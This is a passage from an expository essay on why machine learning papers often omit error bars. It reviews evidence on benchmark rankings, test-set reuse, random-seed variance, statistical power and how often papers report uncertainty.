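Researchers who wanted to publish had a stronger reason to care about rank, because many reviewers expected a new method to beat the best earlier result, known as the state of the art. The Association for Computational Linguistics eventually told its reviewers that a state-of-the-art result was neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, which suggests that reviewers had been asking for one.

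Koch and Peterson (2024) give the fullest account of this incentive in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews and computational analyses. They argue that benchmarking gave AI a clear measure of progress after the funding cuts of the 1980s, but also led to an "epistemic monoculture" concentrated on ever-larger deep learning models. They write that if researchers can publish in prestigious venues only by showing record accuracy, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

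Everingham and colleagues, who organised the VOC challenge, write that making a small improvement on the previous year's winner was a good strategy for entrants. They worried that new ideas would disappear before they had time to mature. They tried awarding prizes for novelty, but found novelty hard to judge objectively and tended to favour methods that also scored close to the record.

This strategy produces the results for which error bars matter most. A team that beats the record by ten points can report a confidence interval without putting its claim at risk, but if the margin is 0.3 points, the interval around the improvement may include zero, leaving the team with no record to report. If reviewers ask for a record but not for an interval, leaving the interval out is safer.

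Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2008–09 and 2018–19, and found that authors appealed to performance as a value in 96% of them. Because the sample included only highly cited papers, the figure doesn't describe the average paper. It also covers only what authors said in favour of their work, and authors can emphasise performance and still report a standard error.

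AI researchers also concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets from 2015 to 2020, according to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). The study covered 43,140 papers, according to a 2023 summary by Koch, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*. Concentration makes it easier to copy a rival's score from an earlier paper instead of running the rival's system again, and copying rules out a paired comparison. The study did not measure copying, so its link to concentration is an inference.

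*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that peer review helps decide which benchmarks count, and that many factors besides an algorithm's quality affect whether it seems superior. A method can do well partly because reviewers favour a benchmark that suits it, and an error bar on the benchmark score would not reveal this.

These studies make a good case that authors had strong reasons to seek high scores, but their evidence that this discouraged error bars is indirect. A direct test would compare reviewers' decisions on similar submissions with and without error bars, and none of these studies did that.

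In 2018 D. Sculley and colleagues called one effect of these incentives the "winner's curse". Their short position paper argued, from selected examples rather than a count of papers, that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of new results. Economists and statisticians use "winner's curse" for the tendency of a winner chosen by a noisy measurement to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose ten teams train equally good networks, and retraining changes a network's score with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the ten will on average score 0.46 points above its true level, more than twice the standard error from 50,000 images. If the winning team retrained its network, this advantage would on average disappear.

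## Whether rankings hold up without error bars

The strongest defence of reporting scores alone is that a record score partly due to luck does little harm if the method is still better than its rivals. Researchers mostly use a benchmark to decide which method to build on, so they need the right order of methods more than they need exact scores. In several large tests, the order has been stable. This surprised many people, because thousands of researchers had been reusing the same test sets, which could make the scores meaningless according to statistical theory.

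### How reuse can inflate a score

The usual standard error is valid only if nobody chose the model by looking at its test score. If researchers fix k models in advance and score them all on n test items, the largest error among the scores grows only with √(log k/n), so testing many models adds little error. But researchers see the scores, keep what worked and adjust the next model, so their choices depend on the particular test items. In the worst case, the error then grows with √(k/n).

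Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated the problem in *The Ladder* with an attack on a leaderboard like Kaggle's. An entrant who knows nothing about the task submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The kept submissions were right slightly more often than chance on the scored items, and the vote adds up their small advantages.

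The simulated leaderboard used 4,000 items. After 500 random submissions, the best one would score about 52.4% by luck, but the majority vote would score about 58%. The simple formula would give that 58% a range of only ±1.5 points, even though the majority vote would be right half the time on new items.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy makes the leaderboard reveal less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores an entrant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score.

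With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions the entrant makes, so the entrant has much less information to exploit. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's error then grows no faster than roughly the cube root of log(kn)/n, which increases far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n). The protection is weaker if one entrant uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the test set then has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

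Blum and Hardt also suggested why reusing a test set might do little harm in ordinary research. If researchers only use it to check whether a new method is well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder. But this explanation works only if they ignore small gains, and printing every new record in bold encourages them to count those gains. The practical version of the Ladder uses an error bar as its margin, one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best.

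### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had spoiled two of the most popular benchmarks. They built new test sets by following the original steps as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of the original validation images, and paid online workers to check them under instructions similar to the original ones. For CIFAR-10, they selected 2,000 new images. They scored 67 existing models on the new ImageNet test set and 34 on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

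Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for most of the ImageNet models. Sampling error can't explain such large drops, since the 95% intervals on the new ImageNet test were at most about ±1 point. If overfitting to the old test were the main cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Instead, the better models tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

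new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To illustrate how this could lower every score without changing the order, they give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model's accuracy is

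Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose σ is 1 and two models score 76% and 80%. If μ rises by 0.5, their scores fall to about 64% and 69%. The order stays the same and the gap even widens a little, as it did in the experiment. This also means that a slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, since harder images could produce it while hiding a small amount of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out overfitting that lowered all the scores by about the same amount.

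### Kaggle competitions and similar mistakes

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test because they usually split their test data at random into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. Its most detailed analysis covered 34 competitions scored by accuracy, one with more than 35,000 submissions. In the four with the most submissions, the typical gap between public and private scores was about one point or less, even among the top 10% of entries.

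Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but they had known defects, such as a split that wasn't random, data from only seven people, or a private test set of 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, about fifty times as many as GPQA Diamond has. They could not calculate error bars for the 86 competitions with other metrics because Kaggle had released only total scores.

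In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offered another reason why reusing test sets had done so little harm. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. If the test images happen to suit one model, they probably suit similar models too, so picking the highest score adds less bias.

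With a test set of 50,000 images, standard theory guarantees a 95% chance that about 257,000 models chosen in advance will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models allows roughly four times as many. The guarantee is weaker when researchers choose models in response to earlier scores, but it also improves when the models are similar.

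Similar mistakes also make paired comparisons sharper. If two equally accurate models differ on 15% of 50,000 images, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

√(0.15/50,000) ≈ 0.0017

or 0.17 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of ±0.34. With independent mistakes they would differ on 38% of the images, and the margin would be ±0.54.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and the studies of Kaggle and model similarity, turned these results into a general defence of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they led to progress despite the reuse of test sets because rankings mostly stay the same from one dataset to the next, even though scores change. He therefore considers rankings, rather than measurements of individual models,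 to be the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Hardt points out that rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, and that ImageNet rankings carry over to many other datasets. In a more demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data meant to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order. This is stronger evidence about designs than the new test sets provide, because Recht and colleagues mostly rescored networks that others had already trained.

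If only the ranking of models matters, accepting more errors in the test data can make sense. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of work by Hardt's group, reports that with unreliable annotators it is best to collect just one label per item. Extra labels would make each item's label more reliable, but the same effort can go into labelling more items.

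Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers, many of whom worked together at Berkeley. It is still persuasive, because it covers different datasets and methods, and Recht and colleagues released their test sets and code. A researcher in 2015 who chose ResNet over AlexNet from ImageNet scores without error bars made the right choice. But new methods are expected to beat the state of the art, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls an "iron rule" of machine learning. Researchers therefore care most about the top of the ranking, where the gaps are often small.

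### Models less than a point apart

In the full ImageNet results that Recht and colleagues published, only models with close scores on the old test changed order on the new one. The 67 models form 2,211 pairs, and only 39 pairs, less than 2%, changed order. In all 39, the two models had been within 0.8 points of each other on the old test. Among the roughly 140 pairs that had been within half a point, about one in five changed order.

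The top four models were two versions each of two designs, PNASNet and NASNet:

| Model | Old test (rank) | New test (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, TensorFlow version | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| PNASNet, PyTorch version | 82.7% (2) | 72.1% (4) |
| NASNet, TensorFlow version | 82.7% (3) | 72.2% (2) |
| NASNet, PyTorch version | 82.5% (4) | 72.2% (1) |

Based on the old test, a paper could have presented PNASNet as the new record holder. On the new test, both versions of NASNet scored higher than PNASNet, but the differences were so small that the four models were effectively tied. With a margin of ±0.34 points, which is typical for a pair, about two thirds of the 39 pairs would have been too close to call. Some of the other changes in ranking may be due to noise in the new test, which had only a fifth as many images as the old one.

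Competition results are often just as close. Blum and Hardt compared the top submission in a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs with each of the next nine, using 8,400 private test items. Even with paired tests, only the eighth and ninth were significantly different from the first after a Bonferroni correction. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their study because many entries have such similar scores that noise alone can reorder them. Their results are therefore better evidence that the scores in large competitions are reliable than that the order of the leaders is.

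The defence that rankings hold up without error bars works for large gaps, which hardly need an error bar, but fails for the small gaps that many papers report. Readers can't tell whether a gap is large or small without an estimate of the noise, because 0.8 points is a lot on a test set of 50,000 images but amounts to fewer than two questions on GPQA Diamond.

### When the level matters

A stable ranking also doesn't help anyone who needs to know how often a system will be right. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how many online workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. Compared with the old test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. This range of about 14 points is as large as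 the spread in accuracy among nearly all neural networks developed after AlexNet.

An ordinary error bar would not have warned readers about this, because the ±0.4 points around a score on the old test account only for chance in which images were drawn, not for a change in the rule for selecting them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks are both right, because they want different things from the score. The ranking of models is enough to guide research. A hospital that can tolerate only a certain error rate needs the score itself to be accurate, as does a developer whose safety policy sets a threshold for a dangerous capability.

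### Language models prepare for different tests

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models. Quanta Magazine introduced him in an October 2026 interview as someone who believes AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. One reason for his doubt is that ImageNet models usually trained on the same images, while developers train language models on different and often undisclosed collections of text. A model trained on material similar to a test can beat a better model that wasn't, then lose to it on another test. A single skill number per model, as in the explanation by Recht and colleagues, is then not enough to predict the ranking.

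In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are meant to measure similar skills. When they gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing, the rankings agreed much more closely. In the paper's 2025 version, a single underlying factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks after this training.

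This suggests that unequal preparation, rather than sampling noise, caused much of the disagreement, so error bars on the original scores would not have resolved it. But the method measures a model's potential after further training. Someone using a model as released still needs to know how it performs without that training, and outsiders often can't retrain a commercial model.

The way an evaluator runs a test can also change the ranking. Epoch AI's *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* explains that differences in setup and in access to the models make it hard to compare scores on the same benchmark. In tests of AI agents, the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, greatly affects scores, especially those of weaker models. If one scaffold helps some models more than others, switching to it can change the ranking.

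Benchmarks that combine many tasks have a further problem, which Hardt compares to combining votes in an election. Suppose a leaderboard sorts models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third. Then two weaker models, C and D, join the leaderboard. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third:

| Models on the leaderboard | A's ranks | A's average | B's ranks | B's average |
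|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| A, B, C and D | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and both still have better average ranks than C and D. Hardt reports that adding weak models can also change the order of the leaders on popular benchmarks, and that more varied tasks make a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. The average ranks that Demšar recommended for comparing algorithms across datasets have the same weakness. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but it gives tasks where scores vary widely more influence on the ranking than tasks where they are close together.

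## Experiments that repeated the training runs, 2017 to 2021

Most of the evidence that rankings hold up comes from scoring trained networks on new test items, which doesn't show whether a method would keep its rank if someone trained it again. Starting in 2017, several groups trained published methods many times and compared the spread of the results with the gaps between methods that papers had reported.

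### Two name taggers, 127 training runs

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran two systems that find names in text. The usual score for this task is F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. Ma and Hovy had published a score of 91.21% and concluded that their system was significantly better than the one by Lample and colleagues, which had 90.94%. Reimers and Gurevych changed only the random seed:

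| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% | 0.18 |

None of the 86 reruns reached Ma and Hovy's published score, and the system with the lower published score had the higher median. The published scores differed by 0.27 points, but the difference between single runs of the two systems has a standard deviation of about 0.30. If each system's scores follow a bell curve around their median, a laboratory that trained each system once would see the system with the lower median score higher about 28% of the time.

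A significance test on the test items would not have revealed this, because it compares trained networks and the papers made claims about methods. Reimers and Gurevych applied one to the best and worst runs of Ma and Hovy's system and got a p-value below 0.0001, even after a Bonferroni correction for the 86 seeds. The two networks did differ in accuracy, although the same method had produced both.

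Picking the run that did best on validation data helped little. For the system by Lample and colleagues, the run with the highest validation score got 90.31% on the test set, and the run with the second-highest got 91.00%.

### Five runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its early choices determine what it sees next, so luck at the start can affect the whole run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. They changed only the random seed between runs, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing the groups gave a p-value of 0.0016.

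This example shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues' paper and all the papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some authors had also reported only their best few runs.

Henderson and colleagues examined common practice rather than one disputed result, and their intervals were wide enough to cover many published gains. On HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for the average reward was 1,920 to 4,165 for one popular algorithm and 2,288 to 5,131 for another. The software also affected the scores. Three implementations of TRPO, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so variation between random seeds can't explain the gap between 1,939 and 205.

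### Equal tuning

The unequal tuning that Drummond had complained about can also reverse a ranking. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automated search to find good settings for three network designs: the LSTM, a standard design from 1997, and the newer RHN and NAS. They scored the designs by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words to which a model narrows its prediction at each step, so lower is better.

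Published perplexities (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, were 69.0 for the LSTM, 65.4 for RHN and 64.0 for NAS, for models of similar size. After Melis and colleagues tuned all three equally, the perplexities were 58.3, 62.2 and 59.7, which put the LSTM, the oldest design, first. New seeds changed the results by only about 0.4, and they considered a gap of 1.0 robust. Error bars based on seeds would therefore have supported the original ranking, because the newer designs' lead came from better tuning, not luck. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM, and the designs scored nearly the same on a third dataset.

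Researchers also found that fixing the seed did not make training repeatable. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. These grew during training until runs with the same seed varied almost as much as runs with different seeds.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues made a similar comparison of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. They tried 100 settings for each of seven versions on four datasets, then retrained each version 50 times with its best settings. The study took nearly seven years of processor time. The score measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is again better. On CIFAR-10, an early version scored 58.5 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and the best of the later ones scored 55.2 with a standard deviation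 of 2.3.

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of the other versions of the generative adversarial network they tested consistently beat an early one. On photographs of faces, one newer version scored 30.0 and the early one 55.0, where lower is better, and that gap was many times larger than the spread between seeds. But on handwritten digits the same newer version was the worst of the seven. They also found that a worse algorithm with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget, so a reader who sees only the best score can't tell whether the algorithm was better or just had more tuning.

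### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a trained language model to one task, takes little enough computing that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned Google's BERT 2,100 times across four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Between runs on the same task, they changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

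On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation between runs was 6.9 percentage points. Part of this spread came from failed runs that did little better than guessing. The failed and successful runs formed two clusters of scores, which a mean and standard deviation describe poorly. On SST, which had far more training data, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

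Dodge and colleagues' best BERT run on RTE scored 77.3%, compared with at most 70.4% in earlier papers that used the same model. On a paraphrase task, their best run scored 91.4, above the published results of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A large part of the apparent progress since BERT could thus disappear if BERT were trained with a lucky random seed. But these scores are inflated, because they were the best of hundreds of runs, selected on validation sets as small as 277 examples. Dodge and colleagues expected the newer models to improve too if given as many runs.

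They also reported that some seeds were better than others, but they tested this by comparing the best seed with the worst after seeing all the results, which makes it too easy to find a significant difference. With a Bonferroni correction for every possible pair of seeds, only two of their eight comparisons remain significant. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that no seed was universally superior, including 42, which has a reputation for being lucky. The paper's scores on RTE had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across five seeds.

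The problem persists with newer models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes from single runs. When the researchers repeated one recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on their 1,000 test items.

### Test sets too small for the gains

Sampling error alone could hide many of the improvements that language researchers were reporting. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated statistical power by simulation. They assumed a true gap between two models and a rate of agreement, generated many artificial test sets, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often it found the gap. For a paired comparison on n items, the smallest gap that a test detects 80% of the time is approximately

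2.8 × √(d/n)

where d is the share of items that exactly one model gets right. In the GPQA Diamond example, with 20 such questions out of 198, this is 6.3 points.

Card and colleagues compared the smallest detectable gap on each GLUE task with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record:

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
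| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons in the papers they examined had adequate power. The figure is rough because most of the papers reported no significance test, so they had to predict how often the models agreed. They suggested enlarging or retiring the MRPC and SST-2 datasets.

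On RTE, a gain of 3.9 points from one run of each method could easily be luck if newer models vary between seeds anywhere near as much as BERT did. The average RTE gain in this table is three times the detectable gap, but the calculation of that gap treats the trained models as fixed and so leaves out variation between seeds. On SST-2, seeds make little difference, but the test set is too small to detect the gains in the table reliably.

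Experiments with human judges had even less power. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. The most common design used 100 items and three judges. With typical variation, such an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. Machine translation tests had more power. A test set of 2,000 sentences gave about a 75% chance of detecting a gain of one point in BLEU, the standard automatic score.

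### Atari and the interquartile mean

Reinforcement learning researchers can't easily solve the problem with more runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 days of processor time. They therefore studied Atari 100k, a smaller benchmark in which a program gets two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. A score of 0 on a game corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human. Papers usually reported the median score across the games, mostly from three or five runs.

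Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each hundred to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median reasonably precisely. An algorithm called DER was probably better than one called OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, going from five runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

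Another reversal came from the scoring procedure, not from seeds. CURL had reported a higher score than DER, but it used maximum scores instead of performance at the end of training. When both were scored the same way, DER scored far higher.

To get more from a few runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm has two runs on each of eight games:

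| Game | Lower run | Higher run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |

The mean over the games is 1.14, which is better than a human, but only because of game 8. The median is 0.40. The interquartile mean drops the four lowest and four highest of the 16 scores, which here removes games 1, 2, 7 and 8, and averages the other eight to give 0.43. If the algorithm had scored zero on its three worst games, the median would still be 0.40, but the interquartile mean would fall to 0.39.

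The interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs separately within each game. In games 3 to 6, each of the eight draws is equally likely to pick either of two scores that are 0.08 apart. The interquartile mean is 0.39 plus 0.01 for every draw that picks the higher score. The 95% interval is 0.40 to 0.46, which contains 254 of the 256 possible outcomes. The same method gives 0.36 to 0.44 for the median and about 0.86 to 1.41 for the mean.

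Two runs keep the arithmetic short but are too few in practice. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were too narrow with three runs and about right with ten. The bootstrap also keeps the games fixed, so the interval does not indicate how the algorithm would do on other games. Since the interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest scores, it can miss an improvement on the hardest games. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of summary can change how algorithms rank, and recommended also plotting the share of runs above each score.

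They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, a run of one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating a run of the method it had supposedly improved on. In a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat. Some later authors have adopted the recommendations. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means with 95% bootstrap intervals.

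### Cheap ways to vary more than the seed

By 2021, rerunning a method with new starting weights had become accepted good practice, but Bouthillier and colleagues found that the data split affects scores more. The most thorough approach is to use a new split, new seeds and a new round of tuning for every run, which took them 1,070 hours for 100 runs. Tuning once and reusing the settings took 21 hours for the same number of runs.

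Tuning once and reusing the settings for every run takes less compute, but the estimate is less precise because all the runs share whatever luck there was in the tuning. Like cross-validation folds, the runs are correlated, so each extra one adds less information. If any two have correlation ρ, no number of them can be worth more than about 1/ρ independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs are no better than two independent ones.

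Making training runs less alike gives a more precise estimate from the same computing time, because the average depends less on any one arbitrary choice. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two independent ones. When they changed only the data split, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and ten, depending on the task. When they changed everything except the tuning, the range was between two and 100.

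Bouthillier and colleagues also compared this variation with improvements listed on Papers with Code. On average, a new record beat the old one by about two standard deviations of a single run. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so the average improvement was about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance.

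Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated researchers who compared one run of each method and accepted the new one if its gain reached the typical published size. These researchers missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and accepted about 10% of the false ones. The team proposed comparing the methods on many splits of the data and accepting the new one if it wins significantly more than half the time and the results are compatible with a true win rate of at least 75%. With 50 splits, this rule missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements and accepted about 5% of the false ones. The team chose the 75% threshold because it worked on their five tasks, so it may not suit others.

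Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much repeated splitting is worth in test data. Their unit is the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. For K splits it is approximately

K/(1 + (K − 1)ω)

where ω measures how far the errors on different splits overlap. This follows from the formula for the variance of correlated cross-validation folds. If ω is 0.2, 20 splits are worth a test set about four times as large, and if it is 0.05, about ten times. In experiments on medical images and restaurant and shop reviews, 20 splits were worth up to about 11 times the test data. Researchers can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop if more would add little.

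Retraining on one fixed split can't achieve this, because every run faces the same test items.

Using more splits can also change which method looks better. On the reviews, BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, but XLM-RoBERTa came first in roughly 70–85% of single-split comparisons, even with extra test data. XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn, which lowered its average, but a single split seldom included a failure. With 20 splits, BERT came first 56% of the time, still not much better than chance. Eve and colleagues also found that significance tests within one round of cross-validation often missed real differences, however many splits they used.

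### Models that are trained only once

Training a frontier model 20 times would cost too much, but as with ImageNet, the cost justifies leaving out only the variation between training runs. Evaluators can use a single finished model to estimate how much its score varies with the choice of questions and the randomness of its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished reasoning models 20 times each. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points between tests, or four to five questions.

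A developer who claims that a new training method caused a gain still needs some idea of how much scores vary between training runs. Researchers have found several methods that can partly replace full retraining.

Repeating only the end of a training run is a way to estimate the variation between runs with less computation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion parameters at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data, which added only 20% to the computation. The average score over ten tests was between 55.5 and 55.7, though scores on one test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The variation between fully separate runs is probably larger, because these three shared the first 90% of their training.

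Researchers can also train small models repeatedly to measure how much the results vary. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, was 0.0076 with new starting weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. Changing either one alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as changing both. A model a thousand times larger may not vary by the same amount, but these figures are a better guide than assuming it doesn't vary.

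Researchers can also save their repetitions for the result that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from a warm-up on artificial data. Most of its results come from single runs because of the cost, but its key comparison, at three billion parameters, uses three seeds. In every category of practical task, the gains had the same sign with all three seeds. If the warm-up made no difference, the three signs would still match a quarter of the time in any one category, so the large gains on two of the tests are more convincing than the signs. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores without the warm-up varied by 1.6 points. With a single seed, the researchers could have reported either a small benefit or a small harm.

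## How often papers report uncertainty, and what checklists changed

Some researchers retrained published models to see how much the scores varied, while others counted how many papers reported any measure of that variation. Demšar had found a standard deviation or confidence interval in about a third of ICML papers from 1999 to 2003. Later counts cover more fields and use different rules. In 2019 NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, began requiring authors to complete a checklist that mentioned error bars.

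| Year | Venue | Papers | What the readers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | Computational linguistics conferences, translation papers | 769 | Significance test on a difference in scores | Highest in 2011 (65.0%), sharp fall from 2016 |
| 2016–2020 | CVPR, highly cited papers | 10 | Any uncertainty or significance test | None |
| 2017 | NeurIPS, supervised learning | 121 | Confidence intervals | 32% |
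| 2017 | NeurIPS, supervised learning | 120 | Formal comparison with another method | 3% |
| 2017 | ICLR, all accepted papers | 194 | The phrase "confidence interval" | 6% |
| 2017 | ICLR, all accepted papers | 194 | A term from significance testing | 6% |
| 2017 | ACL, experimental long papers | 180 | Significance test | 35% |
| 2017 | TACL, experimental papers | 33 | Significance test | 55% |
| 2018–2024 | Six conferences, language model benchmarks | 445 | Uncertainty estimate or test used to compare results | 16.0% |
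| 2019–2020 | NeurIPS and ICLR | Questionnaire; 35.6% and 48.6% of authors replied | Results per model on each task | Typically 4 |

The six rows for 2017 alone range from 3% to 55%, so differences in field or counting rule can affect the figure as much as a decade's difference in date. The drop from the first percentage to the 16.0% near the end may therefore not reflect a steep decline over time.

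### Why the counts for 2017 disagree

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 NeurIPS papers that proposed a new method for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Two of the three read each paper, and the third joined in when they disagreed. They found confidence intervals in 39 papers, but none gave a formula or reference for how the intervals were calculated, so a reader can't tell whether they reflect variation from the choice of test items, the random seed or something else. Only four papers made a formal comparison with another method, such as a significance test.

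Király and colleagues found intervals in about a third of papers, roughly the same share as in Demšar's earlier survey, so these figures don't support their view that practice had probably got worse. Formal comparisons do look rarer, but Király and colleagues acknowledge that Demšar had also counted cruder procedures.

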